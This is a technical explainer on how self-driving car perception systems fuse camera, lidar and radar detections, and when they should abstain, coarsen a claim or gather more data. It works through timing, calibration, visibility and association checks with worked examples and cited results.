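# When Self-Driving Cars Should Abstain or Ask for More Data: Decisions in Multi-Sensor Perception

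## Sensor fusion and the alternatives to a forced decision

Sensor fusion combines measurements from different kinds of sensor into one description of a scene. In a self-driving car, the sensors are usually cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The car's perception system is the software that turns their measurements into a list of vehicles, people and obstacles. It sends this list to the planner, the software that sets the car's path and speed.

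Most perception systems give a definite answer about every object. A detector, typically a neural network, proposes candidate objects, scores each one, and keeps only those above a threshold. This works well when the sensors agree. When they disagree, or when one has no view of the relevant area, a forced answer hides uncertainty that matters for planning. The system could instead give no answer (abstention), give a less specific one, or gather more data first. The sensible choice depends largely on why the sensors disagree, and therefore on how they work.

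### What the sensors measure and how they fail

A camera records a dense grid of pixels, with the colour, texture and outline that separate a pedestrian from a signpost, but it does not measure distance. Projecting a scene onto an image loses depth, as Mustajbasic explains in *Learning-Based Sensor Fusion for 3D Scene Understanding in ADAS and AD* (2026), so software has to estimate it. Low light, direct sun, bad weather and fast motion all degrade the image.

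Lidar times the return of its laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional point cloud, by day or night. The points thin out with distance. Fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses, and dark material can absorb them. *Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes a participant in a robotics experiment who wore a reflective vest over black cotton clothes. The lidar returned points from the vest but none from the clothes.

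Radar sends out radio waves and measures range, angle and relative speed directly. It works in darkness and most weather. However, its data are sparse and noisy, and waves that bounce off several surfaces produce "ghost" targets where there is no object.

Bad weather is only one cause of sensor faults. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the causes into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. An ageing laser diode shortens a lidar's range. A faulty range filter in the lidar's software discards valid returns. In both cases the point cloud looks normal apart from an empty patch, which an empty road would also produce.

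Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, give some idea of how the relative usefulness of sensors changes with the weather. They trained one network on camera, lidar and radar together, then ran it with different subsets of those sensors on K-Radar, a set of real driving recordings that includes fog, sleet and snow. The figures below are average precision for sedans, a score out of 100 that missed cars and false alarms both lower.

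| Sensors in use | All conditions | Normal weather | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.8 | 14.9 | no figure |
| Lidar | 73.0 | 73.0 | 54.5 |
| Radar | 47.3 | 40.7 | 56.5 |
| All three | 79.3 | 78.8 | 65.8 |

Lidar leads by a wide margin in normal weather and falls slightly behind radar in heavy snow. The camera's low score is partly due to the single-camera depth method, which Paek and Kong acknowledge as a limitation, so the table is a poor guide to cameras in general. Cameras do have a serious weakness at night. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The largest loss of accuracy, 62.9%, was at night.

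### A pedestrian that only the camera detects

A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when its camera detector reports a possible pedestrian 45 m ahead, with a score of 0.6. The lidar detects nothing there. Both sensors deliver ten frames a second, so the car travels 1.5 m between frames. It will reach the spot in three seconds unless it slows.

A missing lidar detection is stronger evidence that nothing is there when the lidar has finer resolution. Possenti and colleagues used recordings from a vehicle whose lidar has 128 beams over a vertical field of 40 degrees. Its resolution is 0.2 degrees horizontally and, at its finest, 0.1 degrees vertically, or about 16 cm and 8 cm at a distance of 45 m. At that resolution, a person 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall would receive more than 60 points, in three columns of about 21. At the average beam spacing, the number is closer to 20. A lidar with only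 32 beams spread evenly over the same field has a vertical gap of about a metre at that distance and might put three to six points on the person, few enough for a detector to overlook easily.

Splits of this kind are common in driving data. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Only the camera detector found 13.7% of the labelled pedestrians and 7.7% of objects of all types between 30 and 50 m away. Because these counts include only objects known to be real, they measure how often the lidar detector misses something the camera detector finds, not the chance that a lone camera report is correct. Standard benchmark scores do little to help estimate that chance either. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026),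 the official nuScenes protocol scores pedestrians only out to 40 m and leaves out any object with no lidar or radar return.

### From raw data to the planner

In the example, the camera delivers an image and the lidar a point cloud. Separate detectors convert each into a list of boxes with a class, a position and a score. Association then matches entries that appear to come from the same physical object, which works only if both lists describe the same moment and place. The pedestrian on the camera's list has no match on the lidar's. Fusion merges the matched entries and determines what happens to the unmatched one. Finally, a tracker links objects across frames to estimate their speed and filter out detections that flicker in and out, and passes the resulting tracks to the planner. If fusion dropped the pedestrian, those tracks show a clear road and no sign that the sensors disagreed.

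This arrangement, in which each sensor has its own detector and the system combines the finished lists, is late fusion. Early fusion combines the raw data before any detection takes place. With $X_1,\dots,X_s$ for the data from $s$ sensors and $Y$ for the detected objects, Malawade, Mortlock and Al Faruque (2022), in *HydraFusion*, write the two as

$$Y=\phi\big(\psi(X_1,\dots,X_s)\big)\quad\text{(early)},\qquad Y=\hat\phi\big(\phi_1(X_1),\dots,\phi_s(X_s)\big)\quad\text{(late)}.$$

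Here $\psi$ merges raw measurements, $\phi$ and the $\phi_i$ are detectors, and $\hat\phi$ merges lists of detections. Feature-level fusion, also called mid-level fusion, is between merging raw measurements and merging detections. A separate network for each sensor extracts intermediate features, often laid out on a shared overhead grid, and a common detector processes the combined features.

Fusing sensor data before detection lets weak cues add up. Four lidar points and a faint outline in the image might together be enough for a detection, whereas in late fusion each detector may already have discarded its half of the evidence. But early fusion is sensitive to noise and misalignment, and Paek and Kong point out that tightly coupled feature-level designs assume that every sensor is working. Late fusion tolerates the loss of a sensor and preserves disagreement between detectors so that a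 later step can act on it. A system can also use both approaches. *SARFusion* (2026) presents a detector with parallel camera, lidar and fused branches.

One might expect that adding a sensor can only help. Malawade and colleagues explain why this fails. The standard way to combine several measurements $x_i$ of one quantity weights each by the inverse of its error variance $\sigma_i^2$:

$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

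Suppose a vehicle stands 45 m ahead. Radar measures 45 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and a camera with raindrops on its lens estimates 51 m. The camera's true standard deviation is 6 m, but the software assumes 1 m. The radar and camera weights are then 4 and 1, and the fused distance is 46.2 m with a stated standard deviation of 0.45 m. This estimate is less accurate than the radar's alone, yet its stated standard deviation is smaller. With the correct 6 m, the fused distance would have been 45.04 m. Malawade and colleagues' system selects sensors and fusion stages to suit the driving context, and on real driving data it outperformed early and late fusion by about 14% on average. The weighting formula also needs a measurement $x_i$ from every sensor it includes, so when a lidar returns nothing, the missing detection has to enter the calculation in some other way.

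### Confidence and calibration

The camera's score of 0.6 looks like a probability, but it is one only if the detector is calibrated. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, give the usual test: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 70%, 70 should be correct. A common summary, which Mahin and colleagues also use, is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ detections into $M$ bins by score and averages the gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy:

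$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|.$$

If 600 of 1,000 detections have a mean score of 0.95 and are right 85% of the time, and the other 400 have a mean score of 0.60 and are right 55% of the time, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A detector calibrated for one set of conditions often becomes miscalibrated when conditions change. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection across different settings, notes that confidence scores can become too high or too low, by amounts that differ between classes. The thresholds that engineers set on those scores often stop working as intended too. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used clear daytime images to choose a threshold at which a camera detector would miss no more than 20% of objects on average, but the detector missed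 28 to 36% at night.

Recalibration also doesn't help with missed objects, because only detections have scores. Riedlinger and colleagues stress that ordinary detectors assign no probability to a region without detections being free, although a planner needs that probability for the lane ahead. They propose a camera model that estimates the expected number of objects $\Lambda(A)$ in any image region $A$. Under their assumptions, the probability that the region is empty is $e^{-\Lambda(A)}$, so an expected count of 0.05 gives about 95%. They tested the approach on recorded images from streets, indoor robots and drones, but not in a moving car.

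### Noise and ignorance

Some uncertainty shrinks if the car keeps looking. If single-frame estimates of the pedestrian's distance have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ frames (after correcting for the car's own motion) has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. A typical error of 4 m falls to 1.3 m after nine frames. But if a calibration fault also shifts every estimate by the same amount $b$, the typical error becomes $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n+b^2}$. With $b$ = 3 m, it is still 3.3 m after nine frames and never drops below 3 m.

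The research literature draws a related distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. For driving, *UECP* (2026) classes sensor noise and changing surroundings as aleatoric, and limited training data or gaps in coverage as epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce even aleatoric uncertainty, and a second sensor on a car measures such features. It is therefore a little misleading that textbooks often call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible and epistemic uncertainty reducible. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) observes that the line between the two also depends on the model, since a richer model may explain what a simpler one treats as noise.

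Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, makes the problem precise with a hidden coin. All the training data come from a place where observations are unrelated to the coin, and the task is to predict an observation at a second place, where it always equals the coin. More data from the first place never helps, but a single observation at the second reveals the coin's value. Young therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data can remove from ignorance that only data from elsewhere can remove. The proof concerns training data, but the frames a car's sensor collects while driving can have the same structure.

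In the running example, it matters a lot whether the lidar's misses are independent. Suppose the camera's 0.6 is a true probability, and the lidar never reports anything on an empty road but misses a real pedestrian in 20% of frames. If the misses are independent, five empty frames in a row have a probability of 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 when a pedestrian is present, and the chance that someone is there drops from 60% to about 0.05%. If there is also a 5% chance that the pedestrian is wearing clothing the lidar cannot detect at all, that probability rises to about 0.05, and the chance of a pedestrian is still about 7%. More lidar frames will barely change this, but a radar return or a view from another angle might.

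Software cannot easily determine which situation it is in. A popular way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several copies of a network and measure how much they disagree. Young proves that under some training regimes this disagreement goes to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same.

### The choices open to perception

The system can report a pedestrian or free space 45 m ahead. Reporting free space is a positive claim, so it needs evidence that the lidar could have detected a person there and that it found the space empty.

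The system can also make a coarser claim, such as "obstacle, type unknown". Mustajbasic describes occupancy grids, which divide space into cells and estimate the probability that each is occupied, whatever the object may be. This suits roadside debris or an odd trailer that fits none of the trained classes. Taylor and colleagues describe an earlier method that replaces a long list of candidate classes with their common parent class. A coarser claim is most useful when something is clearly there and only its type is in doubt. It helps less in the running example, where the doubt is about whether anything is there, because "obstacle, type unknown" still implies that something is.

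When a perception system abstains, it makes no claim either way. Ideally it marks the region as undecided, so that the planner can distinguish it from empty road. The system can also try to remove the doubt by seeking more data from additional frames, another sensor or outside help, but this takes time and is not always worth it. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a system, tested in the CARLA driving simulator, that flags unfamiliar objects as candidates for a larger model in the cloud and then checks whether the larger model's help would improve the car's plan. The flagging is imperfect, with a recall of 0.89 for known objects and 0.61 for unknown ones.

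A moving car cannot set a difficult case aside as a photo-sorting program can, because its planner must issue a command in every cycle, and holding the current speed is also a command. Abstaining on a region has the same effect as asserting free space if the planner treats undecided regions as free, and the same effect as asserting an obstacle if it treats them as blocked, in which case the car brakes for every false alarm. The threshold for abstaining matters because the two errors have different consequences. According to Taylor and colleagues, a false alarm may cause an unnecessary slowdown, while a miss can cause a collision and leaves no trace at run time.

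The car can wait only briefly for more data. Stopping from speed $v$ at constant deceleration $a$ takes a distance of $v^2/2a$. At a gentle 3 m/s² the car needs 37.5 m, which leaves 7.5 m, or half a second (five more frames), before it can no longer stop gently short of the pedestrian. At a firm 6 m/s² it needs 18.75 m and can wait 1.75 seconds, less any delay from the computer and brakes. The planner can extend these limits by slowing down while perception is undecided. If it holds its speed instead, after 1.75 seconds it has in effect acted as if the lidar were right, because even firm braking can no longer stop the car in time.

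## Checking that detections describe the same scene

When the camera detects a pedestrian and the lidar doesn't, the sensors may really disagree about what is on the road, or the mismatch may come from a clock fault, a sensor mount knocked out of alignment or a parked van blocking one sensor's view. Detections have a shared scene context when they refer to the same moment, coordinate frame, visible region and physical object. A difference counts as a conflict between the sensors only if it remains after software has checked all four.

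The order of the checks matters because a fault missed by one check can look like a different fault in a later one. *Sparse2comm* (2026), a system for vehicles that share their detections, corrects timing before position because delays and position errors both shift objects on the overhead map.

### Time

A timing offset shifts an object's apparent position by its relative speed multiplied by the offset. At a relative speed of 30 m/s, a 50 ms offset shifts an oncoming vehicle by 1.5 m. If both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s, half of that shift comes from the car's own motion, which the car measures and its software can subtract (ego-motion compensation). The other 0.75 m depends on the oncoming vehicle's speed, which the software has to estimate. For a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s, the shift left after compensation is only 7.5 cm.

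In *AsyncBEV*, Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) measured how much a time offset between sensors affects detection on nuScenes recordings. They took a detector that fuses camera and lidar features and gave it lidar data half a second older than the images, which they regard as a worst case. The figures below are the benchmark's overall detection score, out of 100.

| Lidar data | Static objects | Moving objects |
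|---|---|---|
| Synchronised | 69.0 | 47.5 |
| 0.5 s late, no correction | 44.2 | 26.1 |
| 0.5 s late, ego-motion compensation | 67.5 | 26.8 |
| 0.5 s late, AsyncBEV | 67.6 | 43.4 |

Ego-motion compensation corrects nearly all of the error that a time offset between sensors causes for static objects, but almost none of it for moving ones. AsyncBEV also estimates how fast objects are moving and shifts the lidar features to match. This requires knowing the offset, so it doesn't protect against a clock that is wrong.

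One timestamp per frame is often too coarse. A spinning lidar that runs at ten frames a second takes 100 ms per sweep, so it can scan two objects in the same frame almost 100 ms apart. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a driving dataset, instead averages the timestamps of the points on each object and pairs the object with the camera image closest in time. This raised the average camera-lidar overlap from 0.37 with plain timestamp matching to 0.46.

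Engineers can look for an unknown time offset by trying several delays and counting how many of an object's lidar points land inside its outline in the image. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) did this for three roadside cameras and found best delays of 30, 50 and 65 ms, so each camera needed its own correction.

Late fusion also needs a rule for data that arrive late. *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm* (Fadili, Lecrosnier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that treats measurements within 10 ms of each other as simultaneous. When an older measurement arrives, the system goes back to a stored estimate from that time, updates it with the measurement and predicts forward to the present. It discards any measurement more than 500 ms out of sync.

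A timing fault typically makes moving objects appear twice or shifted along their direction of travel, while parked vehicles still line up after ego-motion compensation.

### Coordinate frame

Each sensor reports positions relative to itself. Software converts them to the car's frame with a rotation $R$ and a translation $t$, known as the extrinsic calibration:

$$p_{\text{car}}=R\,p_{\text{sensor}}+t.$$

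If the rotation is wrong by an angle $\delta$, an object at range $r$ appears shifted sideways by about $r\tan\delta$. An error of 0.5° shifts it by 0.52 m at 60 m, and by 0.39 m at the 45 m of the running example. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) points out that on a motorway such an error can make a vehicle 100 m ahead appear to be in the neighbouring lane. At that distance, an error of 1° shifts it by 1.7 m, about half a lane. *Calibration, Cleaning and Sensor Health*, a technical guide, lists windscreen replacement, bumper repair and suspension changes among the causes of these errors.

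A calibration error displaces parked and moving objects alike, and the displacement grows with distance. This distinguishes it from a timing error, but only if the comparison uses stationary objects while the car is standing still or driving straight. In a turn at 20° per second, a 50 ms timing offset rotates the whole scene by 1° and looks just like a calibration error.

Comparing a camera with a lidar can reveal that one of them has moved, but not which one. Tahiraj and colleagues turned the lidar by 3° in one test and the camera by 3° the other way in another. Both tests produced the same misalignment between the sensors, but the four detectors lost much of their accuracy only when the lidar was turned. Software that always corrects the lidar to fit the camera would therefore do harm whenever the camera had moved.

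FlowCalib therefore checks the lidar on its own. As a car drives straight ahead, stationary objects should move straight back through the point cloud, and a lidar that points slightly to one side makes them drift sideways. On nuScenes data with artificial errors, the method caught 90% of errors between 2° and 5° and 80% of those between 0.5° and 2°, but only 25% of errors that affected pitch alone. It raised a false alarm on 26% of well-aligned samples, and the test removed moving objects using dataset labels that a car on the road would not have, so a single alarm from such a method is weak grounds for changing the calibration.

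Close agreement between two sensors can hide an error inside one of them. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Accuracy*, built six identical camera-lidar rigs and found that calibration had absorbed errors in the lidars' beam angles. Correcting those angles reduced the average error in the estimated sensor position from 7.57 to 3.04 mm, while the usual measures of camera-lidar agreement hardly changed. Position errors of a few millimetres would not affect the matching of pedestrians.

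Some systems recalibrate their sensors while driving. *RLCNet* (2025) reports average rotation errors below 0.25° across lidar, radar and camera, where 0.25° is enough to shift a point 45 m away by about 0.2 m. A wrong correction would introduce errors into every later comparison between sensors, so *CalibSwitch* (2026) keeps each newly estimated calibration separate from the one perception is using. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) applies a correction only if it passes a confidence check, and tests this method with artificial drift.

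### Visibility

A missing detection is evidence of empty space only to the extent that the sensor would have detected an object there. Let $p$ be the probability that a pedestrian is present before the lidar data are considered, and $P_D$ the probability that the lidar would detect one. If the lidar never reports a pedestrian who is not there, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{no detection})=\frac{p\,(1-P_D)}{1-p\,P_D}.$$

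With $p$ = 0.6 and $P_D$ = 0.8, one empty lidar frame lowers the probability to 0.23. If a van blocks the lidar's view, $P_D$ is zero and the probability stays at 0.6, no matter how many empty frames follow.

$P_D$ therefore depends on where the object is and what stands in front of it. *Track Initialization and Re-Identification for 3D Multi-View Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) notes that most tracking algorithms assume objects are detected independently of each other. This assumption fails when objects hide each other. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (Krejčí, Kost and colleagues, 2025) instead averages $P_D$ over the possible positions of the other objects. If there is a 50% chance that a van hides the pedestrian, the expected $P_D$ is 0.4, and one frame without a detection lowers the probability that the pedestrian is there only to 0.47.

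Software can determine what the lidar could observe by tracing each beam from the sensor to its return, which is called ray casting. *On Learning Spatial Structure from Pre-Beamforming Per-Antenna Range-Doppler Radar Measurements* (2026) uses a simple version on an overhead grid. Cells up to the first object count as observed, and cells behind it count as unobserved. In directions with no object, cells count as observed up to the farthest return. Observed cells that contain no object make up the observed free space.

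In the running example, the lidar's list has no pedestrian at 45 m, but the raw returns from that direction could look quite different:

- Beams pass through the place where the pedestrian would be and return from something farther away. This is observed free space, and it contradicts the camera.
- A few beams return from about 45 m. Something is there, but the detector did not recognise it.
- Beams return from a nearer object. The place is hidden.
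- Nothing returns. The beams may have met open sky, fog or dark clothing, or the lidar may be faulty.

Object lists normally discard these distinctions, so a late-fusion system needs to keep a visibility map alongside each list.

Occlusion may hide an object from the lidar but not the camera, because the two sensors are in different positions. Suppose they are mounted side by side, half a metre apart, and the edge of a parked van is 15 m ahead. At 45 m, their lines of sight past that edge are a metre apart, so a pedestrian 0.5 m wide can stand between them, visible to only one sensor.

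**Range limits.** A lidar mounted 1.8 m above a flat road may receive returns from the road surface out to 60 m. The beam that lands at 60 m is 1.8 × (1 − 45/60) = 0.45 m above the road at the 45 m mark, roughly knee height, so it would have hit the legs of a pedestrian standing there. If the road returns stop at 40 m and there is no wall or vehicle behind the 45 m mark, no returning beam has passed through that spot, and it remains unobserved. The maximum range on a specification sheet is not enough to show that the lidar would detect a pedestrian there, because dark clothing reflects less light than a pale test target.

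**Sparse returns.** If all the beams that a 128-beam lidar aims at the pedestrian's reported position return from farther away, that is strong evidence that the space is free. The evidence is weaker with 32 beams, because a person could be partly between them. *SSC-Priors* (2026) warns that distant or grazing beams can make space falsely appear free when a single pass through a coarse grid cell marks the whole cell as empty. Missing returns also call for caution. *FreeDOM* (2025), a mapping method, marks space as free in some directions where the lidar received no return, but acknowledges that a poorly reflecting surface could also be the cause.

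Low confidence from a camera with a poor view is also weak evidence that the lane is empty. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, studied Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that combined camera and radar reports. Except at low speed with something close ahead, its default rule assumed there was no vehicle ahead when the camera's confidence was 50% or lower. In one simulated case, a cyclist cut in 2.9 m ahead. The radar reported an object at 3.9 m, but the system discarded that report because the camera's confidence was too low, and the car hit the cyclist.

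### Object identity

The lidar might have detected the pedestrian but placed them somewhere else. Association tests whether two reported positions are close enough to belong to one object, given each sensor's expected error.

Suppose the camera reports position $z_c=x+e_c$ and the lidar $z_l=x+e_l$, where $x$ is the true position on the ground and $e_c$ and $e_l$ are errors. The position difference is

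$$\nu=z_c-z_l=e_c-e_l.$$

If both sensors detected the same object, its true position cancels out of the difference $\nu$. If the sensors' errors also have zero mean and are independent, with covariances $R_c$ and $R_l$, then $\nu$ has zero mean and covariance $S=R_c+R_l$. The diagonal entries of $S$ are the variances of $\nu$ along and across the road.

A metre of difference means more in a direction where the sensors are precise. To allow for this, write $S=LL^\top$ and rescale the difference to $w=L^{-1}\nu$, whose components are independent with variance 1. Its squared length is the association gate:

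$$d^2=w^\top w=\nu^\top S^{-1}\nu.$$

For Gaussian errors in two dimensions, $d^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds a value $t$ with probability $e^{-t/2}$. Setting this probability to 1% gives $t=-2\ln 0.01=9.21$. A gate at 9.21 therefore accepts 99% of true matches.

A camera determines direction much better than distance. One pixel corresponds to a whole line of points in space, an ambiguity that Li, Yang and Lei (2025), in *CoreNet*, distinguish from a calibration offset. In the running example, let the camera's standard deviation be 4 m along the road and 0.4 m across it, and the lidar's 0.3 m in both directions. Then

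$$S=\begin{pmatrix}4^2+0.3^2&0\\0&0.4^2+0.3^2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}16.09&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}\ \text{m}^2.$$

Now suppose the lidar lists two people beyond the 45 m mark. The first is 7 m farther away than the camera's estimate and 0.6 m to the side:

$$d^2=\frac{7^2}{16.09}+\frac{0.6^2}{0.25}=3.05+1.44=4.5.$$

This passes, so the camera and lidar may have detected the same pedestrian after all. The second person is only 2 m farther away but 1.6 m to the side:

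$$d^2=\frac{2^2}{16.09}+\frac{1.6^2}{0.25}=0.25+10.24=10.5.$$

This fails, even though the second person is closer to the camera's estimate in plain distance. A fixed limit of 3 m would have misjudged both cases.

The gate is reliable only if the stated covariance is accurate. If the software assumes a camera error of 1.5 m along the road instead of 4 m, the first person's $d^2$ rises to 22.4 and the gate rejects the match. The fused list then contains two pedestrians, each detected by only one sensor, so the matching error looks like a missed detection. If the real errors are $k$ times the stated ones in every direction, the gate rejects a fraction $0.01^{1/k^2}$ of true matches, which is 32% for $k = 2$ and 60% for $k = 3$.

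Overstating the covariance has the opposite effect. If the software assumes a combined standard deviation of 1 m across the road instead of 0.5 m, the second person's $d^2$ falls to 2.8. That value passes the gate, so the software could merge two people standing 1.6 m apart and list only one of them.

Even with the correct covariance, the gate in this example covers $9.21\pi\sqrt{\det S}$, or about 58 m² of road, so several people could be inside it at a busy crossing. Detections that pass the gate are only possible matches, and software usually then chooses the set of one-to-one pairs with the lowest total mismatch score. If two candidates have nearly equal scores, that choice is close to a guess.

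Uncorrected timing and calibration errors also distort the test. When two detections come from the same object and the covariances are correct, $d^2$ averages 2. A constant offset $b$ adds $b^\top S^{-1}b$ to that average. The 0.39 m sideways shift from a 0.5° error adds 0.6 in this example, but it would add nearly 4 for a pair of sensors whose combined sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.2 m. An average well above 2 for objects that are easy to match, such as isolated vehicles, suggests an offset or an understated covariance.

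### A test with controlled noise

Fadili and colleagues tested the association rule separately from the detectors. They took the labelled boxes in the nuScenes validation set, about 145,000 objects in 150 scenes, and made two copies with random errors added to position, orientation and size. One copy represented a sensor on the car and the other a source at a random place in the scene. The position error started at 0.2 m in the lowest noise setting and 1 m in the highest, and grew by 1 cm for every metre of distance.

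They then compared several late-fusion methods over five trials. Their own method combines an association score that accounts for uncertainty with a Kalman filter, which weights each new measurement by its expected error. The table compares it with two methods that use fixed limits. Precision is the share of fused boxes that are not duplicates or false objects, but the position error includes all fused boxes.

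| Association rule | Low noise: position error | Low noise: precision | High noise: position error | High noise: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed box overlap | 0.72 m | 100% | 3.44 m | 50% |
| Fixed 3 m distance | 0.58 m | 98% | 2.24 m | 77.8% |
| Uncertainty-aware | 0.51 m | 99.5% | 1.29 m | 100% |

At high noise, the overlap method's precision of 50% means that it merged almost nothing and kept two boxes for every object. Both fixed rules had larger position errors than a single noisy source, whose error was 1.73 m.

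These results support using uncertainty in association, but they were obtained under favourable conditions. The filter received the true noise level, so the experiment did not test misstated covariances. All the classes were correct, every object appeared in the data, and there were no calibration offsets. Delays in nuScenes are at most about 100 ms, and a simpler uncertainty-aware method with no special handling of late data did almost as well.

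### Class definitions

Two detectors can locate the same object and still describe it differently because they learned different categories. One might draw a single "cyclist" box around a rider and bicycle, while another reports a pedestrian and a bicycle. The boxes then overlap, but the labels differ in the same way every time. The centres of the cyclist and bicycle boxes may also be offset, because only the cyclist box includes the rider.

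The usual remedy is to map both sets of labels to a common parent class, such as "vulnerable road user", before comparing them. A detector's failure to report an object is evidence of absence only if the detector has a class for that object. If a lidar detector was never trained to recognise animals, its failure to report a deer is not evidence against the camera's detection of one. Radar clusters often have no class, so they can support a position or speed but not a label.

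Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Coordination as a Bridge*, combine most of these checks in a process they call Information Coordination and Abstraction. It belongs to a neuro-symbolic architecture, in which learned detectors find objects, fixed rules merge the results and a language model reasons about the merged scene. The process first converts lidar, radar and fused camera-lidar detections to the car's frame. For each pair $i,j$ within a distance gate, it calculates a matching cost:

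$$C_{ij}=d(i,j)+\lambda_{\text{cls}}[c_i\neq c_j]+\lambda_{\text{size}}\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert.$$

Here $d$ is the covariance-weighted distance where a covariance is available and the ordinary distance otherwise, $c$ is the class, and $s$ is the size. The bracket equals 1 if the classes differ, which makes a match less likely but doesn't rule it out. The software matches camera boxes last, by projecting each three-dimensional object into the image and comparing outlines there. This avoids relying on the camera's poor distance estimate.

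Unmatched lidar and radar detections stay on the list, marked with their source. An unmatched camera box is included in the three-dimensional scene only if a detector has given it a position. The pedestrian in the running example would therefore be included only because the camera's detector estimated a distance. Merged objects are flagged as ambiguous if their class confidence is low or any source's measurement falls outside a chi-square gate.

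Liu and colleagues compared the process with a simple union of all detections, using recorded data from nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. Redundancy is the share of duplicate reports in the final list, and agreement is how often sensors give consistent classes, positions and headings.

| Dataset | Redundancy: union | Redundancy: coordinated | Agreement: union | Agreement: coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
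| nuScenes | 25.0% | 0.7% | 75.0% | 98.0% |
| Waymo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 70.0% | 95.0% |

A simple union is a weak baseline because it doesn't remove duplicates. On nuScenes, the best feature-level detector in the comparison had 10% redundancy and 90% agreement, with slightly higher detection accuracy. Low redundancy doesn't prove that the merges were correct, because wrongly merging two people also shortens the list. In a separate test against labelled scenes, coordination raised precision from 78.2% to 87.3% but lowered recall from 92.5% to 89.2%. Some real objects in the raw union were therefore missing from the cleaned list, and losing them may matter more for a planner than removing the duplicates.

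### Choosing what to do with the detections

The software should realign detections when it can estimate the alignment error well enough to correct it. It should keep both detections separate when they probably describe different objects or when only one sensor had a view of the object. When it cannot establish that the detections describe the same scene, it should abstain from combining them, neither merging them nor counting one as evidence against the other.

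| What the data show | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Moving objects shift along their path, parked ones line up, and the time offset is known | Timing offset | Realign to a common time, then repeat the association |
| Timestamps are missing, contradictory or too old | Clock fault or stale data | Abstain from combining |
| Parked and moving objects shift sideways, more at greater distance | Calibration error | Realign if an independent check identifies the faulty sensor; otherwise abstain from combining |
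| One sensor reports an object where the other's view is blocked or out of range | Different visible regions | Keep the detection as single-source and do not count the other sensor against it |
| No lidar beams return from the object's direction | Dark surface, open sky, fog or a fault | Abstain from combining and mark the region as unobserved |
| Lidar beams return from beyond the reported object | Observed free space | Keep the camera detection separate and treat the difference as conflict |
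| $d^2$ is above 9.21 and the covariances are trustworthy | Probably different objects | Keep separate |
| Two or more candidates pass the gate with similar costs | Ambiguous identity | Abstain from combining until further data distinguish them |
| Boxes coincide but labels consistently differ | Different class definitions | Realign the labels to a common parent class, then combine |

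## Measuring conflict and finding which sensor is wrong

Once software has ruled out problems with timing, coordinates, visibility and matching, any remaining difference between two sensors' reports is a conflict. The system then has to judge how serious the conflict is and, if possible, which sensor is wrong. It cannot treat every conflict as an emergency, because detectors disagree very often.

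### How often detectors disagree

Cao and colleagues checked 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes against the output of their camera-only and lidar-only detectors. Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects, the camera detector alone found 8.6%, the lidar detector alone found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. The shares change with distance:

| Found by | 0–10 m | 10–30 m | 30–50 m | Over 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
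| Both detectors | 70.9% | 46.2% | 30.2% | 19.1% |
| Camera only | 10.4% | 11.3% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Lidar only | 13.5% | 22.8% | 26.9% | 18.8% |
| Neither | 5.2% | 19.7% | 35.2% | 58.3% |

The recordings contain 6,019 frames, so an average frame has about 31 labelled objects, about ten of which are detected by only one sensor. A system that abstained at every disagreement would abstain in almost every frame of city traffic. A system therefore needs to grade disagreements and to separate those in the car's path from those on a side street.

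Comparing detectors also cannot reveal an object that both of them miss. Even within 10 m, that happened to about one object in 20.

These figures depend on the detectors and on what counts as finding an object. Cao and colleagues used one main pair of detectors, ignored detections with scores below 0.3, and required a detected box to overlap the labelled one by at least 0.3 (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover). A pedestrian's box 0.5 m square fails that test if it is displaced by 27 cm, so some of the "lidar only" pedestrians may be people whom the camera detected but placed at the wrong distance. With weaker camera detectors, the camera-only share of pedestrians fell from 13.7% to as little as 6.4%, but it was always higher than the camera-only share of cars.

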